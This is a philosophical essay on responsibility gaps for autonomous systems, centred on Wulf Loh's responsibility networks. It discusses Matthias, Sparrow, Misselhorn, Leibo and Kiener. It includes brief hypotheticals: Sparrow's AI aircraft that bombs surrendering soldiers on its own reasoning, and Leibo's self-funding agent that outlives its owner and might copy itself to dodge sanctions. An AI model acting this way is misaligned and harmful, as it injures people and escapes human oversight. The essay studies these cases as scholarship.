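# Wulf Loh on responsibility gaps and the distribution of responsibility for autonomous systems

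## The responsibility gap and what Loh means by responsibility

A responsibility gap occurs when an autonomous system causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. In this debate, an autonomous system is a machine that carries out tasks without a human directing each step, such as a self-driving car or a weapon that picks its own targets. It need not have moral principles of its own. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and, if they do, whether anyone can close them.

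Wulf Loh leads research on robotics and AI at the IZEW, the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen. Loh's position on responsibility for autonomous systems comes from two texts. In *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems* (2017), a chapter in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*, Wulf Loh and Janina Loh spread responsibility for a self-driving car over a network of engineers, driver and driving system. They also treat driver and car together as a hybrid system, a single unit that can carry a share of its own. *Autonomous Driving and Perverse Incentives* (2019), a paper written with the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, is about technologies that invite behaviour which defeats their main goal. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists nothing on responsibility for such systems that Wulf Loh wrote alone, so each claim belongs to a pair of authors.

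Since then Loh has mostly written about other things. The publication list on the University of Tübingen's page *Dr. Wulf Loh* includes work on informational privacy, digital civil disobedience and epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their standing as knowers, for instance by trusting an automated pain detector over a patient's own report. The same page lists lectures in Tübingen titled "Ethics of autonomous systems" in 2024 and 2025, and a 2024 talk in Mannheim on the ethics of autonomous robotics. No published version of these talks was found, nor any later article or interview by Loh on responsibility gaps, so this account of Loh's position relies on the texts of 2017 and 2019.

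### Why learning machines seem to leave no one responsible

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004) and gave an argument that later writers still start from. The argument's first premise is that responsibility requires control. We may hold people responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives. Matthias takes this condition from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and applies it to both moral and legal responsibility.

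The second premise is that controlling a machine requires being able to predict what it will do. An operating manual specifies what a device will do in normal use, which transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If I burn my house down while using a candle properly, I am at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because candles are not supposed to explode and I had no way to control it.

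The third premise is that learning machines break this arrangement. A programmer who writes ordinary software can inspect every line, so any error is the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its internal connections, and its maker can find out what it has learned only by testing it from outside. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error and may keep learning while it is in use, so mistakes during use are part of how the method works. Matthias imagines a lift of this kind that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach an optimum, but could not have foreseen or prevented this particular wait.

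Matthias thinks that an operator's supervision often cannot make up for the limits of the manufacturer's foresight, either because the machine has information that the operator lacks or because it works too fast. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area is used because no senior pathologist is available there, and no one can follow in real time the software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the work. Matthias concludes that in a growing class of cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

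The second of the three premises is the weakest, at least in the strict form the argument requires. In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that manufacturers can predict their machines statistically. He dismisses it because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against error. That figure can't rule out any single error, but a manufacturer who has it also knows that three lifts in a hundred will do worse, and sells them anyway. In another footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. It is hard to see why it should be so different, since the sale is what connected the manufacturer to the executive's lost half hour.

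Accidents without a culprit are not new either. Matthias opens with the case of a Mars vehicle that a technician steers from Earth. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common in daily life. We would then have to choose between blaming people for what they could not control and letting the practice of blame, and the liability law built on it, break down.

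Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the problem to war, where absorbing the loss is not an option. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for each death in it. He thinks we owe this even to enemies, because killing people when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin. He describes an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and a human who acted on those reasons would face a war crimes charge.

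Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be tried for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who deployed it accepted the risk. More fundamentally, a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because we hold officers responsible when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow rejects this comparison because an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, is meant to choose its own targets, so the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. To hold the machine responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow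 argues that we couldn't unless it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. No existing or planned weapon came close to that. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Both arguments apply to fewer cases than the phrase "responsibility gap" may suggest. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the dispute over lethal autonomous weapon systems, Ann-Katrien Oimann (2023) separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to target civilians, the machine is a tool and the engineer is responsible. A gap may arise only in the hard cases, where harm occurs although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Sparrow likewise grants that a missile that only finds its own way to a target raises no new question. His argument concerns machines that form and revise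 something like goals and beliefs, and he leaves open how far any real machine will do so.

### Five elements and three capacities

Whether the hard cases leave a gap depends on what responsibility requires. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that the debate about gaps maps onto much older debates in the theory of responsibility, a connection that participants often neglect. Loh and Loh take it into account, opening their chapter with an overview of the traditional notion of responsibility before turning to cars.

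Mark Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh state that notion more fully in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (2020), and note that the same thoughts appear "in a fairly similar way" in the 2017 chapter. The details given here follow their text rather than the chapter's own wording. Much of the notion goes back to a 2014 study by Janina Sombetzki, an earlier name of Janina Loh, who co-wrote the chapter and now publishes as Toni Loh. Oxford University Press also lists the chapter's co-author as Sombetzki. Wulf Loh adopted this concept of responsibility as co-author but did not invent it.

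On this account, being responsible means being answerable, or able to explain oneself when asked. We say that the sun is responsible for melting a candle only as a figure of speech, because the sun cannot explain itself. When we call someone responsible for a killing, we mean more than that they caused a death, because we also want them to explain themselves and accept guilt. The concept is therefore normative, and it presupposes a bearer who can feel addressed by the demand for an answer.

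A complete ascription of responsibility has five elements: someone is responsible for something, to an authority, towards an addressee, under certain norms. Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh illustrate them with a stolen book. The thief is responsible for the theft, to the judge, towards the owner of the book, under the norms of the criminal code. If the norms are moral rules instead, the thief is morally responsible for the same theft, perhaps to their own conscience rather than to a judge.

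The difference between "to whom" and "towards whom" is easy to miss, and Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh think theorists have underrated the addressee more than any other element. The thief answers to the judge, but the owner is the reason anyone demands an answer. If the book had no owner, or if theft were not a crime, there would be nothing to answer for. Fellow citizens are secondary addressees, since the law the thief broke serves their interests.

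In Sparrow's case, four of the scheme's five places are filled, and only the first, the bearer of responsibility, is empty. The bombing is what someone should answer for, a war crimes court could hear the answer, it is owed to the dead soldiers and their relatives, and the laws of war supply the norms. Other places can be empty too. Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh mention situations in which we know who is responsible and for what, but there is no authority to call that person to account. The literature on responsibility gaps is almost entirely about the missing bearer.

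Responsibility can be backward-looking or forward-looking. The thief's is backward-looking, because he has to answer for something that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is the task of bringing something about or preventing it, as when a manufacturer has to test a lift before anyone rides in it. Someone who neglects such a task has something to answer for later. Matthias and Sparrow both ask about backward-looking responsibility, and in the hard cases everyone involved is assumed to have done what could reasonably be expected of them beforehand.

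The bearer of responsibility needs three capacities. The first is communication, because no one can answer for anything without it. The second is autonomy in a demanding sense, which includes being a person, being aware of the context and of the consequences of one's actions, and having some influence over what happens. The third is judgement, which for Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh covers reflection, rationality and a grasp of practices between people, such as promising and trusting. All three capacities come in degrees. For example, people communicate more or less well and have more or less influence in a given situation. Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh infer that responsibility also comes in degrees and is never a matter of "all or nothing".

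They describe this traditional view in order to reject it. They think a concept that ties responsibility to the properties of its bearer will keep failing wherever no one has the right properties, and they doubt that making a network or a hybrid system the bearer helps. This criticism is striking because one of them had published the chapter with Wulf Loh three years earlier, but it is not evidence that he changed his mind.

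### What degrees do to the argument

Matthias and Sparrow both argue that no party is responsible because no party had sufficient control. This inference is valid only if responsibility has a single threshold, with full responsibility above it and none below. If responsibility comes in degrees, less control means less responsibility, and several people may each have some.

Neither Matthias nor Sparrow holds the all-or-nothing view consistently. Matthias writes early on that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility", which allows for degrees, but by the time the gap appears, only "no responsibility" remains. Sparrow says repeatedly that the case against programmer and officer weakens as a weapon becomes more autonomous, but also says that when an agent acts autonomously, it is impossible to hold anyone else responsible for what it does. Sparrow objects to blaming officers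 because they would be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". The injustice is much less obvious without the word "entirely" and with "limited control" in place of "no control".

In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog, a more advanced version of one that Sony sold from 1999, learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops through the apartment and injures a small child. Nobody programmed or foresaw the gallop. On the all-or-nothing view, it may well follow that nobody is responsible. On the graded view, responsibility depends on what each party knew and could influence. The manufacturer had considerable influence and some knowledge, since it built a robot that alters its own gait and sold it for use in homes where children live. The parents switched the robot on, presumably knowing less. Both are responsible to some degree, the manufacturer more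 than the parents.

The graded concept does not close the responsibility gap by itself, however. Most of the capacities on the list belong to a person in general, and Sparrow's officer has them in full, including speech and reflection. But the officer had no influence over this bombing and did not know it would happen. The case against the gap therefore depends on two capacities listed under autonomy, awareness of consequences and scope of influence, which are close to what Matthias calls control. A defender of the gap can accept that these come in degrees and reply that in the hardest cases the degree is close to zero. Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh also write that we can identify someone as a bearer of responsibility if and only if we can reasonably assume that the person has the whole set of capacities, which sounds more like a threshold than a scale. This is compatible with the graded concept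 if some minimum of each capacity is necessary and responsibility grows from there, but then whether someone bears any responsibility depends on where the minimum lies.

Sparrow also has a reply that does not depend on thresholds. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. Whatever their share of responsibility, an officer can explain why the weapon was sent out but not why it bombed men who were surrendering, because those reasons were the machine's.

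## Whether a machine can bear responsibility

If a machine could answer for the harm it causes, there would be no responsibility gap. Loh and Loh came close to this idea in 2017 by including the driving system in their responsibility network. But according to the abstract of *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems*, as long as a car has something like a driver, that person is responsible for the morally relevant decisions that traffic rules do not cover.

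Janina Loh set out the reasoning about machine agency in two single-authored texts, the survey *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) and the German article *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (2018). Both refer readers to the 2017 chapter for similar thoughts, but the survey concludes more firmly than the chapter's abstract that we cannot ascribe responsibility to self-driving cars themselves. The argument below is Janina Loh's, apart from one step that both texts credit to Wulf Loh.

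### Acting as if

The argument starts from *Moral Machines* (2009), a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. They treat moral agency as a matter of degree and measure it by autonomy and sensitivity to values, both of which a hammer lacks. A machine has operational morality when its designers have built their values into it and people still fully control it. Driverless trains, for example, stop whenever there are people on the track, even if the sudden halt may injure passengers. An engineer, not the train, weighed those harms against each other. A machine has functional morality when it has some ability of its own to assess moral matters and respond to them. Wallach and Allen's example is MedEthEx, a program for medical ethics.

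The line between operational and functional morality is not easy to draw. Janina Loh gives an aircraft's autopilot as an example of operational morality, but Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, reads Wallach and Allen as placing it at the functional level because it has considerable autonomy, despite having little sensitivity to values. A self-driving car resembles an autopilot, so the definitions alone do not settle which level it belongs to.

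Janina Loh takes the idea of functional equivalence from the same book. On this approach, we ask whether a machine behaves as if it understood and decided things, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand, rather than whether it really does either. To be ascribed responsibility, a machine would have to act as if it could communicate and had autonomy and judgement. This is a version of the weak AI thesis, which holds that machines can only simulate mental abilities, whereas the strong AI thesis holds that they could in principle really have them. Janina Loh adds that we treat other people in much the same way, since we assume that they have reason, consciousness and free will with no guarantee that we are right.

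Autonomy is the hardest of these capacities for a machine to match, and Wulf Loh's idea was to add the four kinds of autonomy that the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes. Personal autonomy is the ability to form one's own values, goals and ultimate ends. Moral autonomy is the ability to reflect on and adopt one's own moral principles. Rational autonomy is acting on the weightiest reasons, and agential autonomy is performing a genuine action, one that outside factors do not completely determine. Janina Loh expects only humans to have personal and moral autonomy for the foreseeable future. A machine might match rational autonomy, because algorithms can represent reasons, and agential autonomy, because it can change its internal states without an outside stimulus.

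That last test is too easy to pass. An alarm clock changes its internal state every second without outside stimulus, and nobody thinks its ringing is a genuine action. Darwall's distinctions are still useful because they separate choosing a route from choosing what to care about. A self-driving car can weigh a delay against the risk of a collision, but it did not decide how much a collision matters.

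### Kismet, Cog and the car

Janina Loh also ranks machines by the kind of algorithm they mostly run on, a scheme from Janina Loh's earlier work. A deterministic algorithm always turns the same input into the same output by the same steps. Janina Loh calls an algorithm determined but not deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input but may take different steps. For instance, a sorting program can pick its starting point at random and still produce the same alphabetical list. A non-determined algorithm can give different outputs for the same input. In the survey, Janina Loh tentatively places deterministic machines close to the hammer, determined ones at the operational level and non-determined ones at the functional level.

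Kismet, a robot head, can babble, react to very simple questions and move its ears, eyes, lips and head in response to a voice. It does not learn, and its users and operators control it completely. Janina Loh counts it as operational and compares calling it responsible to calling an infant or an animal responsible. The robot Cog can learn, and it communicates and judges better than Kismet. After many attempts to move a toy car, Cog pushes it only from the front or back, because the car doesn't roll when pushed from the side. Nobody programmed Cog to do this. Janina Loh thinks Cog might pass as a weak functional agent, comparable to a very young child.

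Janina Loh thinks the self-driving car communicates and judges at least as well as Cog, but ranks it lower because its autonomy is strictly limited ("for good reasons", according to the German article) and it neither learns nor uses non-determined algorithms. On this view, the car is only an operational agent and cannot bear any responsibility in road traffic. Janina Loh adds that better qualified humans are available, but this second reason fits badly with the view that responsibility comes in degrees. A child who throws a stone through a window is less qualified to answer for it than the adult who suggested it, but we don't usually conclude that the child has no responsibility at all. If responsibility is graded and the car has a little of each capacity, it should have a little responsibility, unless it falls below some minimum, which Janina Loh does not specify.

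The ranking by algorithm also has problems. Janina Loh writes that Kismet's algorithms allow only deterministic results, which should put Kismet in the same class as the hammer, yet classes it as operational. More importantly, unpredictability is not a moral ability. A program that decides at random whether to brake for a pedestrian is non-determined, so this measure would rank it above one that always brakes.

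### Cars that learn

The premise that driving systems do not learn was already doubtful in 2019, when developers were using trained neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. Developers now train driving software on large amounts of recorded and simulated driving. The system has therefore learned, but the trained network usually stays fixed until the company installs a new version, so the individual car generally does not go on learning on the road as Cog did. A further reason to drop the ranking is that it would put a car trained on millions of kilometres of driving next to the hammer, because a fixed network tends to compute the same output from the same input by the same steps.

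The premise fails more clearly for AI agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that run for long periods, remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour. If learning from experience was enough to make Cog a weak functional agent, these agents seem to qualify as well.

The conclusion about cars does not depend on the premise, though. A car can learn to keep its distance from cyclists without considering whether it should, and no argument from a cyclist will make it adopt a better rule. Learning improves its driving but does not give it moral autonomy. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction more generally. Responsibility presupposes autonomy in a strong philosophical sense, whereas roboticists use the word for a degree of independence from human control, and a machine can have some of that without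 raising any question of responsibility. On this view, a car could learn a great deal and still not bear responsibility.

But Janina Loh cannot rest the whole case on moral autonomy and also keep both of the survey's claims about functional responsibility. The survey allows that very complex machines might one day bear such responsibility and partly excuse their makers, much as almost grown-up children partly excuse their parents. It also allows a machine to count as functional without moral autonomy. If moral autonomy is necessary for any responsibility, such a machine could excuse no one. The German article suggests a solution, which is that for now machines might take on responsibility only in a sense that is not purely moral, perhaps a legal one. Legal liability might then not require the moral autonomy that moral blame does.

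Language models make it harder to reserve moral autonomy for humans. A model can criticise a moral principle, including one that its developers trained it to follow, and propose a better one. By the "as if" test, this looks like reflection on its own principles. The model may still not have adopted the new principle, because a conversation does not normally change what it learned in training. An agent that remembers the conversation and acts on it later would come closer to adopting it.

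### Agents that cannot answer

Whether it is enough for a machine to behave "as if" it had a capacity depends on what the capacity is for. To protect pedestrians, a car only has to react as if it understood that they are people. But when someone has died, the relatives want the real reasons and want someone to accept guilt. A system trained on human writing can apologize fluently whether or not it has anything corresponding to regret, so its apology is poor evidence of regret. We can't prove that other people feel guilt either, but that comparison doesn't help much, because they are built as we are and weren't trained on millions of apologies. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), argue that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would lack the necessary autonomy because of its history.

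Misselhorn, Wulf Loh's co-author on perverse incentives, accepts functional equivalence as a basis for agency but not for responsibility. Because designers cannot anticipate every move of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, Misselhorn thinks it makes sense to call such a system an agent. A moral agent must also act on moral reasons, and a reason combines a belief with a desire or something like one. Misselhorn mentions a prototype of a robot vacuum cleaner with an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. If it detects a ladybird and steers round it, it acts on what she calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These function like beliefs and desires but without consciousness, and any meaning they have comes only through programmers and users.

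Such a machine can be a functional moral agent, but Misselhorn holds that it bears no moral responsibility, because that requires free will and intentionality (roughly, having thoughts that are really about something). On this view, agency comes in degrees, but no machine meets the requirements for responsibility. Misselhorn writes elsewhere that people can delegate decisions to machines, but the machines do not take responsibility for them. According to *Instrumental Robots*, most authors on the subject assume that current AI is not a moral agent and so cannot be responsible.

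Misselhorn thinks a responsibility gap can arise when people hand a decision to a machine but nobody can bear the responsibility that would normally go with it. She sees this in the cases that trouble Sparrow, where nobody intended the harm or could have foreseen or prevented it. She doubts that a human supervisor solves the problem, since people can't watch a machine attentively for hours and then intervene within seconds. She also thinks it unfair to hold users fully responsible when the programmers' algorithms decide what the system does.

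The free will requirement is the weaker part of this argument because, as Janina Loh points out, we cannot prove that humans have free will either. The intentionality requirement is harder to dismiss, because a machine whose reasons have meaning only through its makers and users seems the wrong party to ask for an explanation. Misselhorn's distinction between trust and reliance supports the same conclusion. Janina Loh suggests that we could trust Kismet because it cannot step outside the limits set for it. For Misselhorn, that would be mere reliance. When someone we trust lets us down, we feel betrayed and not just disappointed, which makes sense only if we hold them responsible.

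### Assigning obligations anyway

Leibo and colleagues think we should stop asking what a machine really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign to solve practical problems, and they propose separating them. An AI agent could be open to sanctions without having a vote, for example, and could make contracts without anyone settling whether it is conscious. Their model is maritime law. Because a ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and have it sold to pay for the damage it caused, without anyone having to believe that the ship did anything wrong.

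Leibo and colleagues consider an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later causes harm, a rule that every agent must have a responsible owner will not help the victims. They suggest that such agents should be registered, and that a court could seize their money or withdraw their right to operate. They recognise that a sanctioned agent, unlike a ship, might copy itself and come back under a new name. Registration would therefore have to make new identities hard to obtain.

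This could compensate victims, but it does not provide what Loh and Loh mean by responsibility, because a ship can pay but cannot explain its actions. Leibo and colleagues would not be troubled by this. They think the distinction between natural persons, who count as persons because of what they are, and legal persons, such as companies, is left over from a search for essences. The relatives Sparrow describes might well be troubled, because they are owed reasons as well as money. The proposal also creates a risk that a company will let a poorly funded agent do its dangerous work and leave the victims to sue the agent. Requiring agents to hold capital or insurance, an option Leibo and colleagues suggest, would reduce this risk if the sums were large enough.

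Even on the pragmatic view, there is little use in assigning obligations to a self-driving car, because it normally has an owner and a manufacturer whom a court can identify.

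## Dividing responsibility among engineers, companies, users and institutions

If a self-driving car cannot answer for an accident, someone else will have to. Loh and Loh group the many candidates into a responsibility network, an idea from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser that Janina Loh explains in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*. Each party in the network is responsible to the extent that it has the capacities for responsibility. Such networks are very large, combine several kinds of responsibility, and arise where it is hard to say who has to answer for what, or whether anyone can. Janina Loh's examples are the climate, the global financial market and road traffic.

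Nobody is responsible for road traffic as a whole, because it is too big and complicated for a few people to answer for. People can only answer for parts of it, such as preparing young drivers for the moral problems they will meet. Janina Loh also mentions an aesthetic responsibility for attractive roads and pavements. The responsible parties include lawyers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the general public, as well as programmers and car companies.

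One party can be the subject of one responsibility (the one who has to answer), the object of another (what someone has to answer for) and the authority in a third. A car can be an object, or perhaps an addressee, without being a subject. This helps explain the 2017 chapter, whose network, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, consists of "engineers, driver, and autonomous driving system". The system can be part of this network without bearing responsibility.

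So far, though, this describes the problem as much as it solves it. The network is useful only if it helps us assign responsibilities in a particular case.

### One accident, four parties

Suppose an automated car is taking its owner home at dusk. A woman in a long, pale coat crosses the road, the software takes her for a road sign, and the car hits her. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), lists what the parties to automated driving have to do beforehand. Engineers have to build in fail-safes, testers have to try out unusual situations, users have to stay alert and keep within the prescribed limits, and executives must not let commercial goals override safety. If we assume that everyone neglected one of these tasks, the five elements of responsibility might look like this:

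| Who answers | For what | To whom | Towards whom | By which norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Releasing the software after too few tests with unusual clothing | Their employer and their own conscience | The woman | Professional standards and the moral duty not to endanger strangers |
| Manufacturer | Not telling buyers that the car detects people less well at dusk | A civil court and the regulator | The woman and the buyers | Product liability and safety law |
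| Owner | Not watching the road, although the manual required it | A traffic court | The woman | Traffic law |
| Regulator | Approving the car after tests in daylight only | Parliament | The woman and the public | The law that defines the regulator's task |

The manufacturer is an authority to which its engineers answer, but it answers to the regulator, which answers to parliament. If the woman had crossed against a red light, she would bear some responsibility herself, but the others would still be answerable to her. The norms also differ, so a party can comply with one while violating another. For example, the manufacturer may have met every legal requirement and still have acted wrongly by keeping quiet about the car's poor performance at dusk.

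Responsibility is easy to divide in this example because everyone in it did something wrong. If the tests had been thorough, the manufacturer candid, the owner watching but without time to react, and the regulator doing its job, most of the second column would be empty. The network can only divide responsibility that already exists. Some would remain, because no detection system is perfect and somebody decided that this one was good enough. The engineers and the regulator can and should explain that decision to the woman's family. But they would be explaining a rate of error, and the family will want to know why the car hit her.

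### A goal that everyone has to serve

In their paper on perverse incentives, Loh and Misselhorn add a task that all members of the network share. They define a perverse incentive as a feature of an action, technology or social policy that invites behaviour which negates the primary goal of those who introduced it. An ordinary side effect, such as the noise from a new road, can be weighed against the benefits, but a perverse incentive allows no such trade-off because the goal itself is "worse achieved", a phrase they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They therefore object on grounds of prudence, since people who introduce such a technology defeat their own purpose. Users who respond to the incentive need not be irrational, because they may never have shared the goal.

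Suppose a driver-assistance system would save a hundred lives a year if drivers stayed attentive, but some trust it too much and start watching films. If they cause thirty extra deaths, the incentive to pay less attention is adverse, but the system is still worth having. If they cause a hundred and twenty, the roads are more dangerous than before and the incentive is perverse. Misselhorn and Loh distinguish three phases (called "quantitative levels" in a conference abstract), and the incentive becomes perverse only in the last. One phase need not lead to the next, so people who watch closely can stop the process early. There was little evidence that drivers behave as the paper describes. Loh and Misselhorn relied on confidential interviews, knew of no systematic study, and were mainly interested in whether such incentives are possible.

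Whether an incentive is perverse depends on whose goal it is judged against. A manufacturer may mainly want to sell cars, a commuter to answer emails on the way to work, and a city to reduce congestion. If films in the car help sales, the incentive to offer them is not perverse by the manufacturer's own goal, even if people die as a result. Misselhorn and Loh avoid this problem by appealing to the common goal of the network, which they argue is traffic safety. They hold that even actors with a different primary goal "incur the responsibility to act on the common primary goal of the network".

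This goes beyond the division of responsibility in the 2017 chapter because it sets out what the members must do before anything goes wrong. In the pedestrian example, the manufacturer could not defend its silence by saying that its business is selling cars. It would also have to track how owners actually use the car and act if many stopped watching the road.

It is less clear why membership of a network should create such a duty. People don't choose to join, and pedestrians become members just by going outside. A better reason is that a company which puts heavy machines on public roads exposes other people to danger, but then it would have the duty even if there were no network. Safety also can't always come first. A general speed limit of 20 kilometres an hour would save many lives, but no country has one. Loh and Misselhorn measure safety by accidents per mile driven, which is a problem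 because total accidents can rise while that rate falls. If automated cars cut the rate by a third but people drive twice as far because they can work on the way, the number of accidents rises by a third.

Loh has also helped to write documents that could supply norms for organisations. He and fourteen others wrote "From Principles to Practice" (2020), a framework for applying AI ethics. The University of Tübingen lists him on the teams behind VDE SPEC 90012 (2022), on describing the trustworthiness of AI systems, and DIN SPEC 91517 (2025), on requirements for trustworthy AI in police work. Such documents would belong in the last column of the table above, since a specification can help a court or a customer judge whether an organisation took enough care. Because all three are the work of teams, they are not evidence of Loh's personal view of responsibility.

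### Is the network a bearer?

Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh doubt that a network can rescue the traditional concept of responsibility. When theorists find no bearer with the capacities the concept requires, they may be tempted to name a network, a hybrid or "the system" as the bearer instead. Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh object that this keeps the old definition while changing an element that follows from it, which sooner or later leads to inconsistency. They would rather start from the person who demands a response, an idea they take from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. On this view, whoever faces the demand is responsible, so we don't have to search for the responsible party.

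The best reply to the objection is that the network in the pedestrian example bears no responsibility. Every row of the table has an ordinary bearer, a person or an organisation, and the network is only the set of rows. Janina Loh's own survey, published a year before the objection, contains the basis for this reply. In it she doubts that talk of responsibility can serve its purpose without a definite subject, and she adopts Neuhäuser's rule about capacities for cases in which the subject is hard to find. Wulf Loh has not published a reply. The objection is more serious for the hybrid system of driver and car, which is supposed to bear a responsibility of its own.

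Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh also admit that their alternative does not easily scale to global and collective problems. An engineer on another continent will never meet the woman in the pale coat, so it is hard to see how her demand would reach the engineer without something like a network. But Coeckelbergh and Janina Loh are right that calling the rows a network would not help if nobody in any row had enough knowledge or influence.

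### No gap, or too much responsibility

Others think there is usually no responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a Cambridge University Press chapter that draws partly on earlier work by Lode Lauwaert, argues that people can be responsible for a process even if they cannot control it once it has begun. If a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, few people would accept his loss of control as an excuse, because he knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, the occupant of an autonomous car knows that such cars sometimes hit people, even if nobody can say when or where. The chapter therefore names the user as the most obvious culprit, and treats one responsible person as enough to refute the claim that nobody is responsible.

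The comparison with epilepsy is of limited help because we blame that driver for taking an unreasonable risk. Someone who buys an approved car that is safer than a human driver has taken a reasonable risk, perhaps even a commendable one. Under Loh and Loh's graded concept, responsibility also falls more on the manufacturer than on the user in many cases, as it did with Matthias's robot dog. This is the best reply in defence of the network, although Loh has not made it himself. The chapter allows for a responsibility gap where the consequences are unforeseeable, which is where Matthias located it.

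It also distinguishes a gap from what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly two hundred people died. The assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's designers had made mistakes too. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was finding out for what and how much. Loh and Misselhorn suggest in a note that responsibility networks may mitigate or even solve the problem of many hands. That is plausible for cases like the ferry, where an investigator could fill in a table like the one above, but it doesn't help in cases where there is nothing to find out about who was responsible.

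The chapter adds that a responsibility gap might not matter much, because a programmer can repair the system to prevent a repeat, and we can honour the dead without blaming anyone, for instance with a funeral. But a funeral doesn't give the relatives an explanation, which Sparrow thinks is part of what we owe them.

Kiener argues, contrary to Matthias, that there is too much responsibility. He starts with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

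By this test, a crash can make many people answerable. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but both Carol and Dan have to answer for the whole of it. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in holding that a person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too.

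Too many people contributed for us to demand answers from all of them, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that people can ease this problem by voluntarily taking responsibility, which permits others to hold them to account.

A network also gives us a reason to approach some parties before others. In the pedestrian example, the family should go to the manufacturer before the designer of the warning light, since the manufacturer knew more and had more influence. Kiener almost says this himself. He treats answerability as all or nothing, but accepts that responsibility comes in degrees and that it may be appropriate to approach those with more of it first. If so, picking them out is not arbitrary. This argument combines Kiener's concession with Neuhäuser's rule. Loh himself suggests only in general terms that networks help with the problem of many hands.

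Unlike the network, strict answerability also requires the engineers to answer to the woman's family when everyone has done their job. But Kiener points out that being answerable does not require a detailed account of what happened, so the family may be disappointed to hear only "we did our best".

### When the shares do not add up

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, do treat responsibility as a pie, and prove that under certain conditions the slices cannot make up the whole. They call a group of people and AI agents that act together a human-agent collective, and set four conditions for dividing responsibility within it:

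- Only those who had a causal effect on an outcome can have a share in it.
- No one's share can be greater than the probability of the outcome, given what that party did and knew.
- At least one share must exceed some fixed minimum.
- The shares must add up to one.

The theorem is about feedback loops in which humans and machines react to each other. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, roughly how much of its behaviour falls outside what humans have approved and how much of what it believes is independent of its supervisor's beliefs. They show that if *a* is the lowest autonomy of any machine in the loop, then for some outcomes no member's foresight can exceed 1 − *a*. The shares of the loop's *n* members can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than one when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

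For a loop of three, the limit on *a* is about 0.667. In a model of a trading firm, *a* is 0.621, so the shares can total 1.137, which is enough to cover all of the responsibility. If *a* rises to 0.7, the shares can total only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits and oversight boards cannot help unless they reduce the machines' autonomy. The theorem does not apply if humans review what the machines produce and nothing flows back to the machines, however autonomous the machines are.

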